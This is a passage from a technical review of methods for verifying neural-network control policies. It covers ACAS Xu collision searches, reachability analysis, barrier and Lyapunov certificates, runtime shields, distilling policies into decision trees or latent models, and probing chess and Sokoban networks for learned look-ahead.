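3. Run the networks on the grid cells that this set touches, and keep only the states where they really do issue that advisory.
4. Go back another second from the remaining states. Stop when none are left or when one of them is outside the system's range.

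If every branch ends before reaching a state outside the range, the system with rounding is safe. If a branch does reach one, it describes a complete run that ends in a collision, and Bak and Tran replay that run on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

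The same idea lets us check the grid example with a single evaluation of the network. The robot can enter the forbidden bottom row only by moving down from the middle row. The crate blocks the center cell and the run ends at the goal, so the robot could enter only from the start. If the network outputs "up" there, no run enters the bottom row.

For ACAS Xu, the coarsest grid had 1,267,200 collision cells. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when the original networks were used. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks output a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft can't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks' advisory turns it back. In a third, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong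 right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. This makes the network's input jump even though the aircraft's relative position has hardly changed.

Bak and Tran didn't run the same search on the original table, so we can't tell how many of these collisions come from the compression. The first collision may have another cause, since they suggest that a longer range could fix it.

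Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe, in 32 minutes, when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, an aircraft using the original networks collided. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, which may issue different advisories between grid points. An engineer can make the proof apply to the deployed controller by building the rounding into it, which usually reduces performance slightly. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the proof to continuous time.

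Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. In the same-altitude simulations, no aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. These findings are compatible with the favorable simulation results from 2016, which measured average risk (and for an earlier network), because a system can lower the average risk and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

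### Following all the states forward

*Reachability analysis* usually works forward in time from a set of starting states. It computes a set that contains every state the agent could be in one step later, then repeats this from the new set. The computed set is normally larger than the true one, because exact sets quickly become too complicated. This over-approximation is sound because if the larger set contains no forbidden states, the agent can't reach one.

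Suppose x is a robot's position on a walkway, in meters from the center line, and the walkway ends 2 meters from the line on either side. The robot starts within 1 meter of the line. It moves by xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and its network outputs u = −0.5x, so each step halves the robot's distance from the line.

The simplest analysis works out the range of each quantity separately. At first x is between −1 and 1, so u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum is between −1.5 and 1.5.

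| Step | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.38 |
| 4 | ±0.063 | ±5.06 |

The value of 1.5 pairs a position of 1 with a movement of +0.5, but the network outputs +0.5 only when the robot is at −1. The analysis does not track which movement goes with which position. The next step starts from this overly wide range, so the computed range grows by half while the true one halves. By step 2 the computed range includes the edge of the walkway, so the analysis can no longer show that the robot is safe, although the robot is far from the edge.

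One remedy is to keep track of the connection. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN does this by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the original input. In the example, x + u becomes 0.5x, so the computed range is exact. ReLU units bring back some of the error because a linear bound can't match their kink at zero.

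The other remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and analyze each one separately. If we split the walkway example at the center, the simple method gives a range of −0.5 to 1 for the right half and −1 to 0.5 for the left. So a robot that starts within 1 meter of the center is still within 1 meter of it after one step. The same argument applies to every later step, which proves that the robot never falls off. With n equal pieces, the range after one step is ±(0.5 + 1/n). α,β-CROWN combines both remedies and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. But splitting each state variable into ten pieces produces 100 million pieces for a system with eight variables.

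An earlier forward analysis of a simplified collision-avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran report that their backward search handled the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor hours. However, the forward analysis can account for sensor errors and pilot delay, which the backward search leaves out.

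### Certificates that hold for runs of any length

A *certificate* is a function of the state that lets an engineer draw conclusions about a whole run after checking only a single step from every state. A *barrier certificate* B shows that the agent stays out of the forbidden states. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every forbidden state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 in the next state.

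For the walkway, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most 0 wherever the robot starts and at least 3 beyond the edges. After one step, B is 0.25x² − 1, which is at most 0 whenever x² − 1 is. B therefore never rises above 0, so the robot never reaches a forbidden state.

A barrier certificate doesn't show that the agent achieves anything. The robot that pushes against the crate forever has a perfectly good one for the bottom row. A *Lyapunov function* V also shows progress towards a target x\*. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

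V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ) V(xₜ)

With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. On the walkway, V(x) = x² falls by 75% per step. The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the agent reaches the target.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy and a Lyapunov function together. Training alternates between a fast gradient-based search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and updates to the networks that correct those violations. The search can miss violations, so the verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the finished networks over the whole region. Earlier methods ran a slow verifier throughout training.

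They also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to shrink everywhere in a box of states, even where the agent might leave the box at the next step, and then certified only the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside the box. The new condition is that every state in the box either has V(x) ≥ ρ, or has a next state that is still in the box and has a smaller V. In one of their examples, the system moves 10% closer to the center of a square at each step. The older method certifies only the largest circle that fits inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area, while the new one certifies the whole square.

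| System | What the policy receives | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | Full state | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8.9 hours |

In the last two rows, another network estimates the full state from the sensor readings, and the proof also covers its estimation errors. But Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only about where the system starts, so the results don't cover wind or sensor noise. They also found that an earlier group's verification code for a six-variable aircraft had skipped parts of the box, and that the corrected code could no longer complete the proof.

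The condition is hard to check very close to the target, where V and its decrease are both almost zero. In a two-variable example, Li and colleagues therefore relaxed the condition to V(xₜ₊₁) < 0.9V(xₜ) + 0.000001. If the system stays in the region that the verifier checked, this guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, where the added 0.000001 cancels the 10% decrease. The system ends up very near the target but may not reach it exactly.

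### How large a system these methods can handle

Step-wise tools have improved a great deal since 2017. Marzari and colleagues compared tools from VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers, and found that many now perform similarly on the ACAS Xu property that took 110 hours in the table above. On policies for balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and flying in formation, tools that propagate bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, began to outperform exact solvers as the number of checks grew. All of these policies are plain ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions.

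Marzari and colleagues report that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks and that scale is its main obstacle. Yang and colleagues' largest system has eight variables, and they describe earlier work as limited to four. They name images as a goal for future work. Networks with memory are even harder to verify, because their decisions depend on everything that has happened so far. A verifier that considers every possible memory state will report failures that no real history could cause. Transformers are also difficult because their attention layers, unlike ReLU networks, aren't made of linear pieces.

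### Checking each action before the agent takes it

An engineer who can't prove that a network is safe can check each action while the agent runs. This check, often called a *shield*, needs a set of safe states S and a fallback controller known to keep the agent inside S. At each step, the network proposes an action and a model predicts the next state. If that state is in S, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

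Suppose an unverified network controls the robot on the walkway. Let S be the positions within 1 meter of the center, and let the fallback controller output u = −0.5x. If the robot is at 0.9 and the network proposes +0.3, the predicted position is 1.2, so the check rejects the proposal and the fallback controller moves the robot to 0.45. The robot stays in S whatever the network outputs, so even a very large network doesn't have to be analyzed.

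This guarantee covers safety but not performance. A network that always outputs 0 would pass every check and never move the robot. A check based on a Lyapunov function would reject that network because the function's value has to shrink at every step. But this check would also reject useful detours that temporarily take the robot farther from the target.

If the network takes time n, the check takes k and the fallback takes c, and the check rejects a fraction q of proposals, the average time per decision is

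n + k + qc

If the network takes 1 millisecond, the check takes 4, and the planner takes 1 second and handles 2% of decisions, the average decision takes 25 milliseconds. This is 40 times faster than always planning, but the slowest decisions still take just over a second. A robot that can't wait that long needs a simple fallback controller that is always fast enough, even if it earns less reward. A chess program can wait for a planner, and the ChessBench agent falls back on Stockfish in won positions.

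The check assumes that the agent starts in S, its sensors report the state correctly, and the model predicts the next state correctly. If the prediction can be off by up to w meters, the check must accept only actions predicted to bring the robot within 1 − w meters of the center. The fallback controller also has to work everywhere in S despite that error. On the walkway, it always brings the robot to within 0.5 meters of the center, so it can tolerate errors of up to 0.5 meters. Proving this for a realistic system requires a certificate of the kind described above. Marzari and colleagues say these methods shift the burden of verification rather than eliminate it, and that shields have so far worked mainly in small problems with discrete states.

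Another kind of check tests whether the current input is in a region where the network is known to output unsafe actions. Finding the whole region is slow. For VCAS, another collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method called PREMAP took 13 seconds and found 91% of the region. For the spacecraft task, PREMAP found 75%, so a check that relied on that result would miss a quarter of the unsafe inputs.

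When other agents are involved, the check also requires assumptions about their behavior. Bak and Tran point out that no collision-avoidance system can guarantee safety against an intruder that is faster than the aircraft and tries to hit it. A fallback controller for ACAS Xu could therefore guarantee safety only against intruders that stay within stated limits on speed and turning.

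## Verifying a simpler copy of the policy

Many of the proofs so far require a solver to analyze the network itself, which limits them to small networks. An engineer can instead copy a trained network into a simpler form, such as a decision tree, and analyze the copy. The network then serves as the reference planner and the copy as the surrogate. A proof about the copy applies directly to an agent that runs on the copy. If the agent still runs on the network, the engineer must also show that the result holds for the network, which is much harder.

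A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Three questions reproduce the whole table of best actions for the robot beside the drop:

1. Is the robot in the middle row? If so, go up.
2. If not, is it in the right column? If it isn't, go right.
3. If it is, is it in the top row? If so, go down. Otherwise, go up.

The robot starts in the middle row and can enter the bottom row only by moving down from the start. A reader can see from the first line that the robot never moves down from there.

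### How VIPER builds a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree. Like DAgger, it works in rounds, collecting the states that the latest tree reaches and labeling them with the network's actions. The difference is that, before fitting each new tree, VIPER draws a training set from all the data so far, picking each state with a probability proportional to the cost of a wrong action there. This cost comes from the network's own values:

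w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Suppose a wrong step has a penalty of 10 at the warehouse doorway and 0.1 in each of the other nine cells of a run. The doorway makes up 10% of the recorded decisions but 10/(10 + 9 × 0.1) = 92% of the new training set. A tree that outputs the step into the lift shaft then has a very large training error.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem where the policy that agrees with the network more often performs worse. It departs from the network about once per run and earns nothing, while another policy departs in a fixed share of all steps but loses less than one point out of a possible T, where T is the number of steps. They proved that training with these costs keeps regret within about T times the average weighted error, even if a mistake in some states loses much of the reward. The proof needs a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so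 VIPER is a heuristic. Its weights also depend on the worst possible action, so a state can get a high weight because of an action that no reasonable tree would choose.

The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores on Atari Pong (with the positions of the ball and paddles as input), a simplified Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart. They were about a tenth the size of DAgger's trees.

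The simplified Pong has one paddle and a ball that bounces off the other three walls. Within each leaf of the tree, the action is fixed, so the next state is a linear function of the current one, and a standard solver can handle the whole system. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so the proof covers games of any length. At first the solver found a case in which the tree missed the ball, so Bastani and colleagues made the paddle slightly longer and left the tree unchanged.

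The other results are narrower. For the pole, they described a safety check covering ten steps in a linear approximation of the physics, and a stability analysis using a more accurate approximation. For Atari Pong they had no model of the game, so they could check only that small changes in the input don't change the action. They reported that verification was orders of magnitude more scalable than for networks, but they were comparing it with the network verifiers of 2018.

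Later papers found limits to the method and extended it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't perform as well as possible for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree approximates the network well, the extracted tree performs poorly. In *MAVIPER* (2022), Milani, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to several agents that act together.

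### Tree ensembles and formula networks

A single tree may be too simple, so researchers have tried richer copies that solvers can still handle. A *tree ensemble* adds up the scores that several trees give each action. A *formula neural network* has hidden units that compute "and" or "or" over true-or-false features of the state, followed by an ordinary layer that scores the actions.

*Policy predicate abstraction* can verify both kinds of policy, as well as ordinary networks. It groups states by whether they meet conditions such as "x ≤ 5". A solver then checks, for each pair of groups, whether the policy can move the agent from some state in one group to some state in the other. If no chain of moves connects the starting groups to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. If a chain exists but no real run follows it, the method adds conditions and tries again. Only the solver depends on the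 type of policy.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to copy neural policies. On planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, the ensembles nearly always chose the same action as the network and reached the goal equally often, except on a logistics problem from Airbus, where some copies did worse. The ensembles were faster to verify in all but one comparison, often by orders of magnitude. The verifier proved several ensembles safe, some within seconds, although it reached no answer in 12 hours for the networks they copied. On these planning problems, the researchers had already discarded networks and ensembles that failed in simulation, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary copy is safe.

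In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained formula networks on 26 problems. Some networks copied only the teacher's chosen action, and others copied its scores for all actions.

| Policy | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that fail | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
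| Formula networks, copying the action | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula networks, copying the scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

For each problem, the table uses the formula network with the best verification result. The features in these networks are conditions taken from the problem's rules. With a simpler encoding of one feature for each value of each variable, the formulas were five to eight times as long and the verifier settled far fewer cases.

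Verifying the formula network can be much faster than verifying its teacher. In one case it took 43 seconds instead of more than six hours. But the formula networks in the table yielded no more safety proofs than the teachers did. Most of the extra answers were "unsafe", which simulation can often establish with less computation. Putrich and colleagues sampled runs and found unsafe ones for 18 of the 21 teachers that the verifier couldn't settle.

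In the chess experiments, training on action-values worked better than training on best actions. Here, copying the teacher's scores gave worse policies on average than copying its best actions, because formula networks often can't represent the scores accurately. But the policies trained on scores were proved safe more often, possibly because the scores reflect how bad an unsafe action is.

The two studies used different problems, teachers and time limits, so their verification times aren't directly comparable. Tree ensembles have the stronger record relative to their teachers, since they usually kept the teacher's performance and also made new safety proofs possible.

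### When a proof transfers to the network

A copy can be safe even though the original isn't. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained tree ensembles to copy a neural policy that sometimes drives a wheeled robot into a wall. The ensembles turned the robot away at the last step, and the verifier proved them safe. Nothing in the training encouraged this difference, and the researchers call it a coincidence. Putrich and colleagues likewise obtained a safe formula network from an unsafe original on a delivery problem. In both cases, an engineer who relied on the copy's proof to deploy the original would deploy an unsafe policy.

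A proof about the copy also holds for the network if the two choose the same action in every state that the copy can reach, because they then produce the same runs. If the copy is a decision tree, each leaf covers a box-shaped set of states, so an engineer could use a network verifier to check that the network picks the leaf's action throughout the box. But this requires analyzing the network, which the copy was supposed to avoid.

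Usually the engineer knows only how often the two agree. Until their first disagreement they go through the same states, so

P(network fails) ≤ P(copy fails) + P(at least one disagreement in the run)

Suppose that they agree on 97% of decisions, and that a run has 50 steps with independent disagreements. The chance of at least one disagreement is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78

If disagreements between the copy and the network are independent of one another, the network could fail in up to 78% of runs even if the copy provably never fails. Without independence, the share of runs with a disagreement could be anywhere from 3%, if the same few runs contain all the disagreements, to 100%.

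### A test with drones that exchange messages

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to transfer results from decision trees to networks for a team of simulated drones. In the main experiment, five drones have up to 200 steps to reach three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, each drone sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells.

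Farooq and Iqbal trained a tree for each drone on 100,000 of the networks' decisions. The trees matched 78.2% of the networks' actions with only the drones' raw observations as input, and 97.9% with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. They matched only about 85% when the networks' messages were lists of continuous numbers instead of fixed codes.

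They then translated the trees into a finite model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in such models. A single model of all the drones would be too large, so they checked the drones in pairs and added up the collision probabilities. If the probability for each pair is correct, the total is at least as high as the probability that any drones collide. The five-drone analysis took 52 minutes, and the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety.

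These results aren't a proof about the trees, because the model differs from them in two ways. It sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, more often at leaves where the network's actions varied across 20,000 examples kept out of training. It also represents the drones outside the pair by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal state that they don't claim guaranteed bounds. For seven drones, their allowance for errors also exceeds their safety limit of 1%. They allow 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs, which adds up to 1.68 points, yet they conclude that the collision probability stays well below 1%.

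To transfer results to the networks, they give a worst-case bound. If the tree disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of decisions and a run has H steps, then

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + Hε

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as the paper acknowledges. The term counts only one drone's decisions, and counting those of all five would raise it to 21.

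They therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and compared the results with PRISM's figures for the trees.

| Event | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team reaches at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team reaches all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

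The match is much closer than the bound because the bound treats every disagreement as a collision. Most disagreements do no harm, since the tree's move may be just as good as the network's, or the drone may correct it a step later. Disagreements can also prevent collisions. Only 7% of disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. This amounts to 0.29 per drone in a full-length run (0.021 × 0.07 × 200), so most of these must have been harmless too.

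The tree model trails the networks by a wider margin, 4.4 points, at reaching all three targets, which takes many good decisions in a row. About two thirds of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where messages from several drones affect the choice.

The close match doesn't prove that the trees' safety carries over to the networks, because the evidence about the networks comes from simulating them. About 20 collisions in 10,000 runs limit the networks' collision rate to roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, for the starting positions tested, without using the trees. The trees can still help an engineer understand the policy, although each has about 1,800 questions. Farooq and Iqbal suggest reading only the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

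### Copying the environment as well

Another approach simplifies the environment along with the policy. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2022), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez distilled a trained policy into a small *latent model*. One network, φ, assigns each real state to one of a finite number of latent states. The model gives the probability of moving from one latent state to another, and a new policy chooses its action based only on the latent state. A computer can then calculate the policy's value in the model exactly. The same researchers published an improved training method in 2023.

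The agent can use the latent policy in the real environment by applying φ to each state before choosing an action. It then follows the same policy that the engineer analyzed, so the engineer only has to check how closely the model matches the environment.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, measure this with a loss L. At each step, they compare the model's probabilities for the next latent state with the real ones, using half the L1 distance from the simulation lemma, and L is the average over the states that the policy visits. If values lie between 0 and 1, the average difference between a state's value in the model and its real value is at most

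γL / (1 − γ)

This has the same form as the simulation lemma, but with the average error on visited states in place of the largest error anywhere.

The real probabilities are unknown, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate L from simulated runs. At each step, they record the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next, then subtract the average of these probabilities from 1. About 15,000 steps are enough to say with 95% confidence that L is at most 0.01 above this estimate. A guarantee that holds with a stated probability and to within a stated error is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC).

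The estimate is too high when the environment is random. If a fair coin flip determines the next state, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5.

### A planner built on latent models

Delgrange and colleagues used these models to plan routes through buildings with many rooms. They trained one policy for each direction in which the agent might leave a room, this time directly on the latent model, so they didn't need a separate copying step. Each policy's value in the latent model is the chance of leaving by the intended exit without harm, discounted for the time it takes.

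The planner multiplies these values along a route. Two rooms with values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, while a longer route through three rooms with values of 0.95 each gives 0.86, so the planner chooses the longer one. It has to keep track of which door the agent came in by, because the chance of reaching an exit safely can depend on it. The planning problem grows with the size of the map, not the number of states inside the rooms, so a standard algorithm can find the best plan.

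The plan is provably the best in the latent model for the given room policies. How well it works in the real building depends on the model's errors. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the error of the whole plan stays small if the losses in the separate rooms are small and training covered all the states in which the planner will use each policy.

They tested the method on a grid world and on the video game Doom, both with moving opponents. They trained only four policies for each environment and reused them on larger maps or against more opponents. Each row of the table comes from 30 runs.

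| Environment | Runs that reach the target | Value in the model | Value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, 8 opponents | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 opponents | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The values are lower than the success rates because γ is 0.99, so late arrivals count for less. In Doom, the model's predictions are close to the observed values. In the grid, the prediction for nine rooms and three lives is 43 times too high, though the paper calls the grid predictions consistent with the observations.

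The formal bound is too loose to explain the good match in Doom. The upper limits on L range from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom and from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid. Even the smallest gives a bound of 99 × 0.32 ≈ 32 on the error of a value that lies between 0 and 1. Some of the measured loss probably reflects the opponents' random movements rather than mistakes in the model, but the estimate can't separate the two.

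The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) calls current estimates of this error conservative and often static. Delgrange argues that verifying a policy only after training is brittle when the agent keeps learning, and proposes updating the guarantee as new data arrives. In his example, a delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. The average loss can stay low because the robot has rarely taken the shortcut, so Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data on it.

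## Looking inside the network for a planning process

Two networks can choose the same action in every state an engineer tests but compute it differently. Suppose the robot's network now receives a map of the grid, and the crate is in the center cell of every training map. One network has learned to go around the crate along the top row. The other traces a path from the robot to the goal and outputs the first move of that path. The two networks take the same actions on the training maps, so a decision tree fitted to either one's actions would be the same. If someone pushes the crate up into the top row, as in the first example, only the second network finds the direct route through the middle.

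Researchers therefore check a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, for signs of look-ahead. Look-ahead gives an engineer a better reason to expect sensible actions in new states than a learned pattern does. But finding it doesn't show that the network is reliable, because the look-ahead may stop too early or rest on wrong predictions.

### What probes and interventions can show

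A *probe* is a small model that predicts some fact, such as the agent's next turn, from the activations. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, the probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights wₖ and adds up the results:

scoreₖ = wₖ · h

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose activation h₁ is 1 when the robot is about to turn left and −1 when it is about to turn right. A second activation, h₂, always equals h₁, but no later part of the network uses it. A probe that takes only h₂ as input still predicts every turn correctly.

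In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations and record what happens to the output. Setting h₂ to −1 has no effect, while setting h₁ to −1 makes the robot turn right, so the network uses h₁. Researchers can set an activation to zero (*ablation*), replace it with its value from a different input (*activation patching*), or add a chosen vector, often the probe's wₖ, to the activations (*steering*).

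Both methods need controls. A probe may compute the answer itself from a description of the board, so researchers train the same probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights for comparison. An intervention may just damage the network, so they compare it with random changes of the same size. Even then, an intervention can create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

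### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a Leela Chess Zero network with 109 million parameters. Like the Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned, it had learned to copy tree search, and in these experiments it played without search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at the square where a future move will land.

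They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line of play. They discarded the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong, and also those that a weaker network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve them. About 22,500 remained. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

For the patching experiment, they altered one square or piece on the board, choosing alterations that had a large effect on the preferred move of Leela's network but little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela's network on the original board, but replaced the activations at one square with those from the altered board. They measured the change in the *log odds* of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.

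In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55.

They also found one way this information reaches the current decision. Transformers move information between positions through components called *attention heads*. In one head, a single number controls how much information flows from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

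A probe given the first move predicted the third in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often. Jenner and colleagues' selection favored hard puzzles that the network solves, many of which begin with a sacrifice. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they can't tell whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does process alternative lines, and that its look-ahead extends up to seven moves but depends heavily on the position.

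### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses the *logit lens* to find the move that the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. This technique switches off the later layers and passes the activations directly to the part that produces move probabilities. In a tournament between these partial networks, strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 1082 after layer 10 and 2268 for the complete network.

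In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using much the same selection as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct moves before it had been played.

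The network's look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. Patching and ablation had similar but somewhat smaller effects, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe moves, which protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. They tested this by steering one of the network's last layers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had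 previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved.

The experiment shows that a preference for safety affects the choice, but it doesn't isolate whether that preference overrides look-ahead. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain may therefore come from generally more aggressive play, which suits puzzles because many of them reward a sacrifice.

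Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the training labels on each forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The regret in these positions therefore comes almost entirely from the network's errors in copying the search. Removing the last layer's influence everywhere would do harm, because that layer brought the network closer to the right answer in the puzzles the network solved. The full engine also finds the forgotten moves if it searches enough when choosing a move, but it needs more search than it would with the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

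An engineer who located the look-ahead and assumed the network always plays the resulting move would be wrong in thousands of these positions, including some where the player needs only two moves to reach checkmate.

### Plans in a network that learned Sokoban

The Sokoban networks learned from reward alone, with no planner to copy. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The DRC design has three layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*.

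Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the planned routes.

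They then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They used the probes' weights to steer it towards the long route and counted a success only if it solved the level by that route.

| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
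| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random vectors varied widely between trials but were far worse on average. The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is weaker and consists mainly of examples in which the map first shows a blocked route and then changes to a longer one that works.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult standard levels in 2024. The box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Their results also show how much a probe's ability to predict moves can differ from its ability to influence them.

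| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The network often resisted changes that would have pushed a box into a dead end. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5% for the box probe but was still only 20.7% for the player's direction.

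### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers with one number for every square of the board. They classed 59 of these as path channels. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

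1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets.
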